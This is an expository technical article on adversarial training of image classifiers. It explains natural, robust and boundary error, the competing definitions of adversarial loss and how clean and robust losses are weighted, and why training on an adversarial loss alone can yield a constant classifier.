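# Combining standard and robust losses in training, and why an adversarial loss alone can yield a constant classifier

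## Natural, robust and boundary error

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as a digit from 0 to 9 for a scanned character, or "spam" or "not spam" for a message. Neural networks do this very accurately on ordinary inputs but can fail badly on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to mislead them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) found that a network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered test images, although a person could still read them easily. Adversarial training, a defence in which the network learns from both altered and ordinary inputs, reduced this to 17.9%.

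Training a network means adjusting its parameters to make a loss small, where the loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on the training data. Adversarial training needs a loss that counts failures under attack. If that loss counts only changes of answer, a constant classifier has zero loss, because it gives every input the same label however the input is altered. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes this classifier as the trivial case of a robust model with no predictive power. One common practice is to add the ordinary loss on unaltered inputs and set a weight between the two losses. Whether this is necessary depends on what the adversarial loss counts, and researchers have used the term "adversarial loss" for at least three different quantities.

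### Classifiers, perturbations and losses

With two classes, the labels are +1 and −1. The network computes a real-valued score f(x), and the classifier's label h(x) is the sign of that score. With k classes, the network computes k scores, and h(x) is the class with the highest score.

The adversary may replace an input x with any x′ whose distance from x is at most ε, the perturbation radius. These points, including x itself, make up the perturbation ball around x. Researchers working on images mostly measure distance in the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. A common radius for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 0.031 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels.

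The 0/1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Gradient methods cannot minimise it, because a small change to the network's parameters leaves almost every prediction the same, and the gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere. Practitioners instead train on a surrogate loss, such as cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true label. Another surrogate is the hinge loss, which for two classes is max(1 − y·f(x), 0). It is 1.1 for a wrong prediction with y·f(x) = −0.1 and 11 for one with y·f(x) = −10, while the 0/1 loss is 1 for both.

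Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form from which much later work starts. They choose the network's parameters to minimise

average over (x, y) of the maximum, over x′ in the ball around x, of L(x′, y)

where L is a surrogate loss and y the true label. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is training. For the attack they use projected gradient descent, or PGD. The search starts at a random point in the ball, computes how the loss varies with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and puts the result back into the ball if it has strayed outside. After a fixed number of such steps, the training algorithm updates the parameters on the perturbed inputs, with their original labels, as if they were ordinary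 data.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point in the ball. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based searches would do little better, but they acknowledge that isolated points with a much higher loss may still exist.

### How the errors add up

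Draw an input x with its true label y at random from the data distribution. Three error rates then describe a classifier h:

- Natural error: N = Pr[h(x) ≠ y].
- Robust error: R = Pr[h(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in the ball around x].
- Boundary error: B = Pr[h(x) = y, and h(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in the ball around x].

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced the term boundary error, because it measures how often a correctly classified input lies within ε of the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier switches labels. They also gave the decomposition on which most of the later argument rests:

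R = N + B

The proof has two cases. If h(x) is wrong, x counts towards N and also towards R, since x belongs to its own ball, but not towards B, which requires a correct prediction at x. If h(x) is right, x does not count towards N, and the conditions for R and B are the same. In both cases, the contribution to R equals the sum of the contributions to N and B, so averaging over the distribution gives R = N + B.

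Zhang and colleagues report that a CIFAR-10 network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method has 87.30% natural accuracy and 47.04% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Its natural error is therefore 12.70%, its robust error 52.96% and its boundary error 40.26%. For every image the network misclassifies without an attack, there are about three that it classifies correctly but misclassifies under attack.

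An attack gives only a lower bound on robust error, because robust error is defined over every point in the ball and an attack tries only a few. The gap can be large. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used a one-step attack to train a network on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. At a radius of 16 brightness levels, the network's accuracy was 73.9% against one-step perturbations and 1.5% against a multi-step attack. They also found that some networks were more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, because the one-step attack used the true label and left a recognisable trace of it in the image. True robust error cannot be lower than natural error, so such a result is a sign that the attack is missing the worst points, sometimes even the unperturbed input itself.

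### What "adversarial loss" can mean

The term "adversarial loss" can mean boundary error, robust error or prediction change. Prediction change is the share of inputs x for which some x′ in the ball has h(x′) ≠ h(x), so it does not depend on the true label. Every input falls into one of four cases, and the table gives the 0/1 loss for each.

| Input | Natural error | Prediction change | Boundary error | Robust error |
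|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right throughout the ball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right at x, wrong somewhere in the ball | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong at x, same label throughout the ball | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong at x, different label somewhere in the ball | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The most important case for constant classifiers is a wrong answer that stays the same throughout the ball. It doesn't count toward prediction change or boundary error. Only robust error includes every misclassified input. Prediction change includes some of them, but only because the prediction changes within the ball, so an input is no longer counted if the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout. The table also shows that boundary error is never larger than prediction change, which is never larger than robust error.

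All three are in use. Mądry and colleagues use "adversarial loss" for the worst-case loss against the true label, which is robust error under the 0/1 loss. Kurakin and colleagues write that they typically care about misclassified adversarial images only when the network classified the clean image correctly. These cases make up boundary error. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) write that existing work defines an adversarial perturbation by a change of prediction, but their next sentence gives the usual training objective, which compares the prediction with the true label.

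Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions by what each compares h(x′) with. Prediction change compares it with h(x). Corrupted-instance risk, their name for robust error, compares it with the true label of x. They prefer to compare it with the true label of x′, which gives a different result whenever a perturbation can change the input's true class. Their taxonomy also helps explain why the loose usage survived. If the classifier is right on every unperturbed input, the last two rows of the table are empty, and prediction change, boundary error and robust error coincide. The choice of definition therefore makes little difference on easy benchmarks, where natural error is below 1%.

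The differences between the definitions grow with natural error and are total for a constant classifier. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that the precise definition is often left implicit. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, still finds that authors confuse the definitions and make claims that look contradictory only because of this confusion. Some training methods now use the distinction between natural and boundary error. *Robust Alignment* (2026) separates misclassified inputs, correctly classified inputs that a perturbation can make wrong, and the other correctly classified inputs. It applies full perturbations to inputs far from the boundary and milder ones to inputs near it, on the grounds that the milder ones help natural accuracy and hardly affect robustness.

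### Mixing weights and boundary weights

There are two obvious ways to combine a standard and a robust objective. One can take a weighted average of natural and robust error, with a mixing weight α between 0 and 1 on the robust part. Or one can keep natural error whole and add a penalty β × B, with a boundary weight β of 0 or more. For the 0/1 loss the decomposition connects them:

(1 − α)N + αR = (1 − α)N + α(N + B) = N + αB

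A mixing weight of α therefore gives the boundary error a weight of β = α. Weighting natural and robust error equally gives β = 0.5, and using robust error alone gives β = 1. A weighted average cannot raise β above 1, but a separate penalty on the boundary error can have any weight.

What happens above 1 is easy to miss. Rewriting the penalised objective in terms of robust error gives

N + βB = βR − (β − 1)N

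and for β > 1 natural error now has a negative sign. Between two classifiers with the same robust error, the objective then favours the one with *more* ordinary mistakes. Moving a failure from "wrong under attack" to "wrong anyway" lowers the total.

With a surrogate loss, the mixture still equals the standard loss plus α times the excess of the worst-case loss over the standard one, but that excess is no longer the boundary error. For example, an input with hinge loss 1.1 at x and 4 at the worst point in the ball adds 2.9 to the excess but nothing to the boundary error, because the classifier is wrong at both points.

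Readers need to translate α and β when they compare papers, because authors attach the same Greek letters to different terms. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, put λ on the standard risk, so a larger λ means less emphasis on robustness. Suggala and colleagues put λ on the adversarial term, so a larger λ means more emphasis on robustness. Zhang and colleagues, in their training method TRADES, divide the penalty by λ.

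| Work | Objective in its own symbols | Weight in the terms used here |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | α × clean loss + (1 − α) × adversarial loss, α = 0.5 | mixing weight 1 − α = 0.5 |
| Kurakin and colleagues | clean losses + λ × adversarial losses, rescaled, λ = 0.3 | mixing weight about 0.23 |
| Mądry and colleagues | adversarial loss only | α = β = 1 |
| Suggala and colleagues | standard risk + λ × adversarial risk | β = λ |
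| Zhang and colleagues | standard loss + penalty / λ | β = 1/λ |
| Javanmard and colleagues | λ × standard risk + adversarial risk | α = 1/(1 + λ) |

So λ = 6 means a boundary weight of 6 in Suggala et al., a boundary weight of 1/6 in Zhang et al., and a mixing weight of 1/7 in Javanmard et al. The figure for Kurakin et al. is (0.3 × 16) / (16 + 0.3 × 16), because 16 of the 32 images in each of their batches are adversarial.

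The entries for Suggala and colleagues and for TRADES need qualification. Suggala and colleagues study several adversarial risks, and β = λ holds exactly for the one that subtracts the loss at x from the worst loss in the ball, with both losses measured against the true label y. Setting λ = 1 then gives the plain robust loss, as they point out. The TRADES penalty, from Zhang and colleagues, compares the network's output at x′ with its output at x, so its 0/1 counterpart is prediction change, which is an upper bound on boundary error. The weight on that bound is β = 1/λ.

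### What a constant classifier scores

A constant classifier has zero boundary error, so its natural and robust errors are equal at every radius. With k equally common classes, it is right on 1/k of the inputs, whether or not they are attacked, which is 50% for two classes and 10% for CIFAR-10. When some classes are more common than others, the most accurate constant classifier predicts the most common class. If 99% of messages are harmless and 1% are malicious, a classifier that calls every message harmless has natural and robust accuracy of 99% each, but it catches no malicious messages. Averaging the accuracy over the two classes gives 50%, which is a fairer measure of its performance.

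A small gap between natural and robust accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a defence is good. One defence in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison has 27.07% natural and 23.54% robust accuracy. Its boundary error is 3.53%, less than a tenth of the 40.26% computed above for the network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, yet both its accuracies are far lower. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends always reporting accuracy on clean data beside robustness, because a defence that loses much of its clean accuracy may be useless where attacks are rare.

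With β = 1/λ = 6, Zhang and colleagues used TRADES to train a CIFAR-10 network with 84.92% natural and 56.61% robust accuracy, which gives a natural error N of 15.08% and a boundary error B of 28.31%. The 0/1 version of the training objective, N + βB, is about 1.85 for this network and 0.90 for a constant classifier, and a stronger attack could only widen the gap. The constant classifier has the lower value at any β above about 2.65. Training on the surrogate loss therefore did not find the minimiser of the 0/1 objective at β = 6.

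## When a constant classifier minimises the adversarial loss

A classifier minimises a loss if no other classifier has a lower loss, so a loss can have several minimisers. Every constant classifier minimises prediction change and boundary error, whatever the data. A constant classifier minimises robust error only if inputs of different classes lie close enough together. How close they must be depends on the perturbation radius and on how common each class is.

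### Prediction change and boundary error

Both of these losses are fractions of inputs, so neither can fall below 0. A constant classifier never changes its prediction, so it scores exactly 0 on both, the lowest possible value. This holds for any data, number of classes, norm or radius. It also holds whichever class the classifier predicts, even the rarest.

The same argument covers any loss that subtracts the loss at x from the worst loss in the ball, because a constant classifier has the same loss everywhere in the ball and the difference is 0. *On Adversarial Risk and Training* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018), the first version of *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, defines adversarial risk as such a difference, using labels from a reference classifier such as human vision. The paper minimises this risk together with the standard risk, which penalises a constant classifier's mistakes.

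Non-constant classifiers can also minimise the adversarial loss. If the classes form clusters with wide gaps between them, a classifier can label every input correctly and keep each label fixed throughout the ball around that input. Its adversarial loss is also 0, so minimising that loss alone doesn't favour it over a constant classifier. Boundary error is minimised even by a classifier that is wrong on every input, because it excludes inputs misclassified at x.

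Without gaps in the inputs, only constant classifiers reduce prediction change to 0, so this loss has no useful minimiser. Suppose the inputs are spread over the whole interval from 0 to 1, and a classifier gives different labels to two points p and q. If we move from p to q in steps shorter than ε, two successive points a and b must have different labels. Every input between a and b is within ε of both, and its label differs from that of a or b, so its prediction changes within the ball. These inputs have positive probability, so the loss is above 0.

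### Robust error and conflicting inputs

Robust error includes the mistakes a constant classifier makes. The best constant classifier predicts the largest class, so its robust error is 1 minus that class's share. This is the minimum only if no other classifier has a lower robust error.

If inputs with different labels always lie more than 2ε apart, some classifier has a lower robust error than every constant classifier. The balls of radius ε around inputs of different classes do not overlap, so a classifier can give every point in a ball the label of the input at its centre, which makes its robust error 0. The required distance is 2ε rather than ε because the adversary can move either input. If two inputs with different labels lie 1.5ε apart, their midpoint belongs to both balls, and the classifier can give it only one label.

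Two inputs conflict, then, if they have different labels and lie at most 2ε apart. No classifier can be right throughout both balls. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned this observation into an exact formula for two equally common classes. Pair each input of one class with an input of the other, using every input once, and choose the pairing with the smallest share D of pairs that do not conflict. Then

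lowest possible robust error = (1 − D)/2

The lowest robust error is 0 when no two inputs conflict (D = 1) and 1/2 when every pair conflicts (D = 0). In the second case, a constant classifier achieves the minimum.

*Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) derives the same formula and shows that the first case, where a constant classifier is optimal, occurs exactly when the ∞-Wasserstein distance between the two class distributions is at most 2ε. This means that one distribution can be turned into the other without moving any input by more than 2ε.

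Bhagoji and colleagues point out that, for a finite dataset, the formula is essentially a classical theorem about matchings in graphs. If we draw a line between every two conflicting inputs and select as many lines as possible with no endpoint in common, the number of selected lines is the smallest number of inputs on which a classifier can fail. This also holds when one class is rarer than the other. For example, if a dataset has 990 harmless messages and 10 malicious ones, and each malicious message has its own harmless counterpart within 2ε, every classifier fails on at least 10 messages. The classifier that calls everything harmless fails on exactly 10, so it is a minimiser, even if the other 980 harmless messages are nowhere near a malicious one. It can therefore be much easier for a constant classifier to minimise the adversarial loss when one class is rare.

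A constant classifier is less likely to minimise the adversarial loss when there are many equally common classes. With k such classes, its robust error is 1 − 1/k. The pairing argument still applies if the data can be sorted into groups of k inputs, one from each class, in which every two inputs conflict, because at most one input per group can then be robustly correct. Real image datasets are far from meeting this condition at the usual radii. A single classifier with lower robust error is enough to rule out constants, and *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) cites a CIFAR-10 network with 71% robust accuracy at a radius of 8 brightness levels. A constant classifier has 10%, so the network would still be better even if the attacks used to test it had missed many harmful perturbations.

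### The striped example

Zhang and colleagues constructed a small example in which a constant classifier minimises the adversarial loss. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The labels alternate in stripes of width ε, starting with −1, and 1/(2ε) is a whole number, so both labels are equally common. With ε = 0.1, there are ten stripes. Inputs from 0 to 0.1 have label −1, those from 0.1 to 0.2 have label +1, and so on.

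The Bayes classifier labels every stripe correctly, so its natural error is 0. But every input lies within ε of the edge of its stripe, so the adversary can always push it into a stripe with the other label. The boundary error and the robust error are therefore both 1. The "all-one" classifier always outputs +1, so the adversary cannot change its output. It is wrong on half the inputs, so its natural and robust errors are both 1/2.

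No classifier has a robust error below 1/2. To prove this, pair each input x in a −1 stripe with the input x + ε in the next stripe. Every input then belongs to exactly one pair, apart from a few edge points with probability zero. The two inputs in a pair have different labels, and each lies in the other's ball. With ε = 0.1, for example, 0.03 is paired with 0.13. A classifier that is robustly correct at 0.03 must answer −1 at 0.13, where the correct label is +1. The same argument applies to every pair, so the classifier fails on at least one input in each, and its robust error is at least 1/2.

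This argument uses the true label of the unperturbed input. In the striped example, every successful attack on the Bayes classifier moves the input to a place where the true label is different. Whether that counts as an error depends on how error is defined, and Suggala and colleagues would not count it.

### Weighting natural and boundary error

The pairing also settles what happens when one adds natural error to the objective. For each pair, count two points for every natural error and one for every boundary error. If the classifier is wrong at either input, the pair scores at least 2. If it is right at both, its answers at the two inputs differ. Each input lies in the other's ball, so both count as boundary errors and the pair again scores 2. There are two inputs in a pair, so the average score per input is at least 1:

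2N + B ≥ 1

Since R = N + B, this also means that natural and robust error add up to at least 1. A classifier with a robust error of 1/2 must therefore have a natural error of 1/2 as well. Some non-constant classifiers also have these errors. For example, with ε = 0.1, a classifier that outputs −1 up to 0.4 and +1 above it has the same two errors as a constant, because it already misclassifies all inputs near 0.4. But no minimiser of robust error is more accurate than a constant classifier.

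The lowest value of the weighted objective N + βB follows in two steps:

- For β ≤ 1/2, the objective equals β(2N + B) + (1 − 2β)N. The first term is at least β and the second is at least 0, so the total is at least β. The Bayes classifier attains this value.
- For β ≥ 1/2, the objective equals ½(2N + B) + (β − ½)B. The first term is at least 1/2 and the second is at least 0, so the total is at least 1/2. Constants attain this value.

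The lowest adversarial loss is therefore the smaller of β and 1/2. When β < 1/2, only the Bayes classifier minimises the loss, apart from changes on a set of inputs with probability zero. When β > 1/2, constant classifiers minimise it instead of the Bayes classifier.

At β = 1/2, both are minimisers, and so is any classifier that follows the stripes over part of the interval and answers +1 on the rest, provided that it switches at a multiple of 2ε. Let t be the point where it switches. Its natural error is (1 − t)/2 and its boundary error is t, so

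N + βB = 1/2 + (β − 1/2)t

The table gives the values for ε = 0.1, with t = 0.4 for the mixed classifier.

| Classifier | N | B | R | N + βB at β = 0.49 | at β = 0.50 | at β = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.490 | 0.500 | 0.510 |
| Bayes up to 0.4, then +1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.496 | 0.500 | 0.504 |
| All-one | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

A small change of weight can replace the classifier completely because the objective is linear in t. The minimum is at t = 0, the all-one classifier, if the slope is positive, and at t = 1, the Bayes classifier, if it is negative. Raising β from 0.49 to 0.51 turns the slope from negative to positive. The minimum value of the objective rises only from 0.49 to 0.50, but natural error rises from 0 to 1/2 and robust error falls from 1 to 1/2. Intermediate classifiers minimise the objective only when β is exactly 1/2.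 In the striped example, the whole classifier switches at once because every pair is alike. If the data consist of several regions far apart, the objective is a sum over the regions, and each can switch at its own weight, so the change can come as several smaller jumps.

For the 0/1 loss, the mixing weight α equals β, so the same threshold applies to the weighted average (1 − α)N + αR. Adding the standard loss to the robust one therefore excludes constants here only if the standard loss has more than half of the weight. The equal weights that Goodfellow and colleagues used would give an exact tie. Replacing boundary error with prediction change, as TRADES does, makes no difference, because prediction change is at least as large as boundary error and equals it for all three classifiers in the table. Zhang and colleagues describe only the two extremes of TRADES on the stripes, where it tends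 to the Bayes classifier as λ = 1/β goes to infinity and to the all-one classifier as λ goes to 0. Under the 0/1 loss, it switches directly from one to the other at λ = 2.

### Less artificial distributions

Constant classifiers also minimise robust error on distributions more ordinary than alternating stripes, once the radius is large enough. Frank calculated the exact radius for several one-dimensional cases. In the simplest, the two classes are equally common and follow normal distributions of the same width. The Bayes classifier, which switches labels midway between the two means, also minimises robust error up to a radius of half the distance between them, and constant classifiers minimise it from that radius on.

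Suppose the means are −1 and +1 and the standard deviation is 0.25. The Bayes classifier then has a natural error of about 0.003%. Its robust error is 2.3% at ε = 0.5, 34% at ε = 0.9 and 50% at ε = 1, the same as a constant classifier's. At any radius above 1, a constant has the lower robust error, even though the Bayes classifier is almost perfect on natural data. An adversary with ε = 1 can shift one class up by 1 and the other down by 1, which centres both bell curves on 0 and makes them indistinguishable. This is true whatever the width of the curves, so making the classes tighter does not raise the radius at which a constant becomes better.

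Adding a standard loss helps more here than it does on the stripes. At ε = 1, the Bayes classifier has a natural error of almost 0 and a boundary error of almost 1/2, so its N + βB is about β/2, compared with 1/2 for a constant classifier. Any β below 1 rules out the constant, so adding even a little standard loss to the robust loss is enough. On the stripes, β had to be below 1/2 because paired inputs are ε apart, so predicting both correctly produces two boundary errors. With the bell curves at ε = 1, paired inputs can be 2ε apart, and predicting both correctly need produce only one boundary error. At ε = 2, each input has a partner within ε, so the inequality 2N + B ≥ 1 holds again and constants minimise the objective for every β from 1/2 upwards.

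Label noise lowers the ε above which a constant classifier minimises the adversarial loss. In another of Frank's examples, the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the label is +1 with probability 3/4 to the right of 0 and 1/4 to the left. A classifier that switches at 0 fails on all inputs within ε of 0 and on a quarter of the others, so its robust error is 1/4 + 3ε/4. A constant classifier's error is 1/2, so it does better once ε exceeds 1/3. Without label noise, the robust error of the classifier that switches at 0 would be ε, and a constant would do better only once ε exceeded 1/2.

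Changing the radius can cause a jump, as changing the weight can. Frank also considers a distribution on the same interval in which one class is twice as common as the other. One class becomes more frequent from left to right and the other less frequent. The lowest possible natural error is 22.2%. Just below ε = 0.22, the classifier with the lowest robust error has a natural error of 22.4%, only 0.2 percentage points above the minimum. Just above that radius, a constant classifier is effectively the only minimiser, and its natural error is 33.3%.

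A constant classifier sometimes only ties for the lowest robust error. In Frank's last example, a rare class with 10% of the data occupies the middle of the interval, from −1/4 to 1/4, and the common class lies on both sides. When ε is at least 1/8, always predicting the common class minimises robust error, at 10%. At ε = 1/8, however, a classifier that assigns the stretch from −1/8 to 1/8 to the rare class has the same robust error and a natural error of 5% instead of 10%, so it has a lower combined loss than the constant classifier if natural error is given any weight.

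### Linear models trained with cross-entropy

These results concern the 0/1 loss. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) notes that research on bounds for all classifiers had been restricted to this loss, although cross-entropy is more common in practice. For linear models, Theorem 1 of *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) is an earlier result that deals with cross-entropy directly.

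A linear model gives each class j the score w_j · x, the sum of the input's coordinates, each multiplied by that class's weight for it. If all weights are zero, all scores are equal and each of the k classes gets probability 1/k. The cross-entropy is then log k for every input, perturbed or not. The theorem compares other models with this one.

For some sets of weights, scaling all the weights by a common factor gives the lowest worst-case loss when that factor is zero, so no rescaled version of the model beats a constant. Liu and colleagues prove that any set with this property keeps it as the radius ε increases, because a larger radius never lowers a model's worst-case loss, while the loss at zero weights stays at log k. They also prove that beyond some radius every set of weights has this property. Zero weights then minimise the worst-case loss, and the trained model is a constant.

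Their proof of the second part has a gap, because the radius depends on the weights and, with three or more classes, grows without limit as the weights shrink. A shorter argument gives a single radius that works for all weights. Let ε be at least as large as the norm (distance from the origin) of every training input. The adversary can then move every input to the origin, where all scores are 0 and the loss is log k. The worst-case loss is therefore at least log k for any weights, and zero weights attain this minimum. If the model also has a constant term for each class, it minimises the worst-case loss by outputting the class frequencies for every input, which is again a constant.

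This radius is about thirty times the usual 0.031. For images with pixel values from 0 to 1, the origin is a black image and an image's ℓ∞ norm is the value of its brightest pixel, so the radius is close to 1.

The exact radius can be much smaller, and for two classes it is easy to find. Liu and colleagues give the worst-case logistic loss as the average over the data of

log(1 + exp(−y w · x + ε‖w‖\*))

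where ‖w‖\* is the most that a perturbation of norm 1 can change w · x. This loss is convex in w, so w = 0 is a minimiser exactly when no small step away from it lowers the loss. Let m be the average of y·x over the data. For small w, the loss is approximately log 2 + ½(ε‖w‖\* − w · m), and w · m can be as large as ‖m‖ × ‖w‖\*. Zero weights are therefore optimal exactly when ε ≥ ‖m‖. When the classes are equally common, m is half the difference between their means. For the two bell curves, this gives a radius of 1, the same as for the 0/1 loss, but on other data the two radii need not agree.

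Liu and colleagues note that a deep network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the theorem does not carry over to deep networks. Linear models and networks can differ greatly even on four inputs at the corners of a square, with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) labelled +1 and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) labelled −1. The average of y·x is zero, so a linear model does no better than a constant even at ε = 0. A network can learn to classify all four inputs correctly, and because inputs with different labels are 2 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, zero robust error is possible at every radius below 1.

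The adversary is guaranteed to defeat every classifier only at the most extreme radii. At ε = 0.5, it can turn any image into the same uniform grey, for which any classifier, including a network, gives only one prediction. Liu and colleagues did see some deep networks become constant during training, but their theorem does not explain this, because training can get stuck at a constant classifier even when better ones exist.

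## The case for training on the robust loss alone

Some researchers see no need to add a clean loss, meaning the standard loss on unperturbed inputs, to the robust loss. Robust error already includes every natural mistake, including those of a constant classifier, so a network with a low robust error also has a low natural error. With equal weights, the sum of natural error N and robust error R is 2N + B, where B counts the mistakes that only an adversary can cause. This treats an ordinary mistake as twice as bad as one that requires an adversary, which someone who cares only about the worst case has no reason to want.

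### The objective and its guarantee

The standard form of this view is the objective of Mądry and colleagues, the average over the data of the worst loss in each ball. They trace problems of this kind back to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions around 1940. As a formula, one step of PGD is

x′ ← Π(x′ + a · sign(∇L))

where a is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and Π returns any stray pixel to the nearest permitted value.

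For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 brightness levels and seven steps of 2 levels each. The adversary may therefore set a pixel of brightness 100 anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and a brighter pixel raises the loss, the first step takes it to 107. The second would take it to 109, so Π sets it to 108. All pixels move this way simultaneously, and after the seventh step the image enters the training batch with its original label.

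The main attraction of the objective is that a small value guarantees correct answers throughout the ball. For cross-entropy this is easy to quantify. If the network is wrong at some point in the ball, another class is at least as probable there as the true one. The true label then has a probability of at most 1/2, and the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. Every input that counts towards robust error therefore adds at least 0.69 to the total, which gives

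robust error ≤ average worst-case loss / log 2

An average worst-case loss of 0.07 means a robust error of at most about 10%, whichever attack the adversary uses within the perturbation ball. A low loss also rules out a constant classifier. With ten equally common classes, a network whose output ignores the input has an average loss of at least log 10, or about 2.30. If any network has a lower worst-case loss, no constant classifier minimises the objective.

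In practice the guarantee is weaker, because PGD may miss the worst point in the ball, and a low loss on the training images does not ensure a low loss on new ones.

The outer minimisation needs the gradient of a maximum, and the worst perturbation changes as the network changes. By Danskin's theorem, if the loss is continuously differentiable and the worst input is found exactly, one can hold that input fixed and compute the ordinary gradient of the loss there. A step against that gradient lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks usually violate the first condition and PGD violates the second, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. They used the gradients anyway, and the loss on perturbed images fell steadily during training.

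### The original results

Mądry and colleagues used PGD training with ε = 0.3, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, for a network on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The network had 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% against their strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 random restarts. With ordinary training, the same network had 99.2% accuracy on clean images and 6.4% under a one-step attack.

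On CIFAR-10, PGD training lowered the natural accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide network from 95.2% to 87.3%, a drop of 7.9 percentage points, compared with 0.4 on MNIST. The network's accuracy under a 20-step attack was 45.8%, which they considered significant but "still far from satisfactory". As far as they knew, no earlier network had reached such levels against so broad a set of attacks, and they trained theirs without a loss term for clean examples.

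### Networks that collapse

The same paper contains the first awkward result for this view. Mądry and colleagues started with a very small MNIST network, with 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 units in a third, and kept doubling its size. Small networks trained against PGD at ε = 0.3 ended up predicting one fixed class for every image, although ordinary training could make the same networks accurate.

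Mądry and colleagues blame limited capacity, the range of functions a network can represent. A simple boundary may separate two sets of points but still cut through the balls around them, so a robust network needs a more complicated boundary than an accurate one. They argue that a network too small to represent this boundary must sacrifice natural accuracy to gain any robustness. Consistent with this, larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss.

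Kim and Wang (2022), in *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, report the same failure on photographs. They trained a small network from a beginners' tutorial on CIFAR-10 at the usual radius. With PGD training it collapsed at each of the three learning rates they tried, and their results table lists "collapse" instead of accuracies. Ordinary training of the same network gave 68.8% natural accuracy and no robustness. A second network, with four times as many channels in its last layers, did not collapse under PGD training and reached 49.1% natural and 31.5% robust accuracy.

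However, the tutorial network could do better than a constant. Kim and Wang also trained it with their own method, which shrinks a perturbation wherever the full one would make the network too unsure of the true label. On 1,000 test images, one setting gave 57.9% natural accuracy and 25.9% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack. A constant gets 10% on both. A stronger attack might lower the 25.9% somewhat, but probably not to 10%. Too little capacity therefore does not explain why PGD training produced a constant, at least as measured by 0/1 loss. The constant could still have the lower cross-entropy, because confident mistakes can push a network's average loss above the constant's 2.30 even when the network is right on a quarter of the images.

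### How training gets stuck

Liu and colleagues' theorem on constant minimisers covers only linear models. They looked for the cause in the early training of CIFAR-10 networks, recording the size of the gradient, the robust error on the training images and the distance from the starting point over the first 2,000 parameter updates. With a small ε, the gradients were large, the parameters moved quickly and the error fell, but with a large ε, the gradients were small and the network stayed near its starting point.

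An untrained network is already close to a constant classifier. For MNIST at ε = 0.4, Liu and colleagues measured an average worst-case loss of 2.343 over ten random parameter settings, slightly more than the 2.303 of a network that gives every digit a probability of 1/10. An untrained network can therefore lower its worst-case loss a little just by responding less to its input. To get below 2.303, it must learn features that survive the attack, which it lacks at the start of training.

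A network can also become constant in a way that training cannot undo. Many networks use units that output 0 whenever their input is negative. A unit that outputs 0 for every training image is called dead, and no gradient passes through it. Adversarial training favours dead units because no perturbation changes their output. When all the units in one layer die, the earlier layers stop learning and the later ones receive the same input for every image, so the network's output is constant. Liu and colleagues observed this mostly in narrow networks with a large ε.

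### Raising ε gradually

If collapse is a failure of optimisation, changing the route that training takes should prevent it, with the final objective left alone. Liu and colleagues tested this by starting at ε = 0 and raising the radius during training. In their linear schedule the radius at epoch d of a warm-up lasting D epochs is

ε = the smaller of ε_target and ε_max × d/D

On MNIST, with ε_target = 0.4 and ε_max = 0.8, the radius reaches its target halfway through the warm-up and then stays there. The experiments also included a cosine schedule.

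The clearest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' narrow MNIST networks. One has 4 filters in its first layer, 8 in its second and 128 units in its third, twice the widths of the smallest network in Mądry and colleagues' capacity experiment. With ε fixed at 0.4, training failed to converge. With either schedule, the same network reached what Liu and colleagues call competitive results at the same final radius. Kim and Wang list a network with these widths among those that collapse under PGD training, even at ε = 0.3, although its natural accuracy is above 99%. The fixed radius therefore prevents a network of this size from learning. The even smaller networks that collapsed in the other two papers may lack capacity, since Liu and colleagues tested none narrower than this one.

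Liu and colleagues also tried keeping ε fixed and raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten epochs, but at the higher learning rates training sometimes failed to converge.

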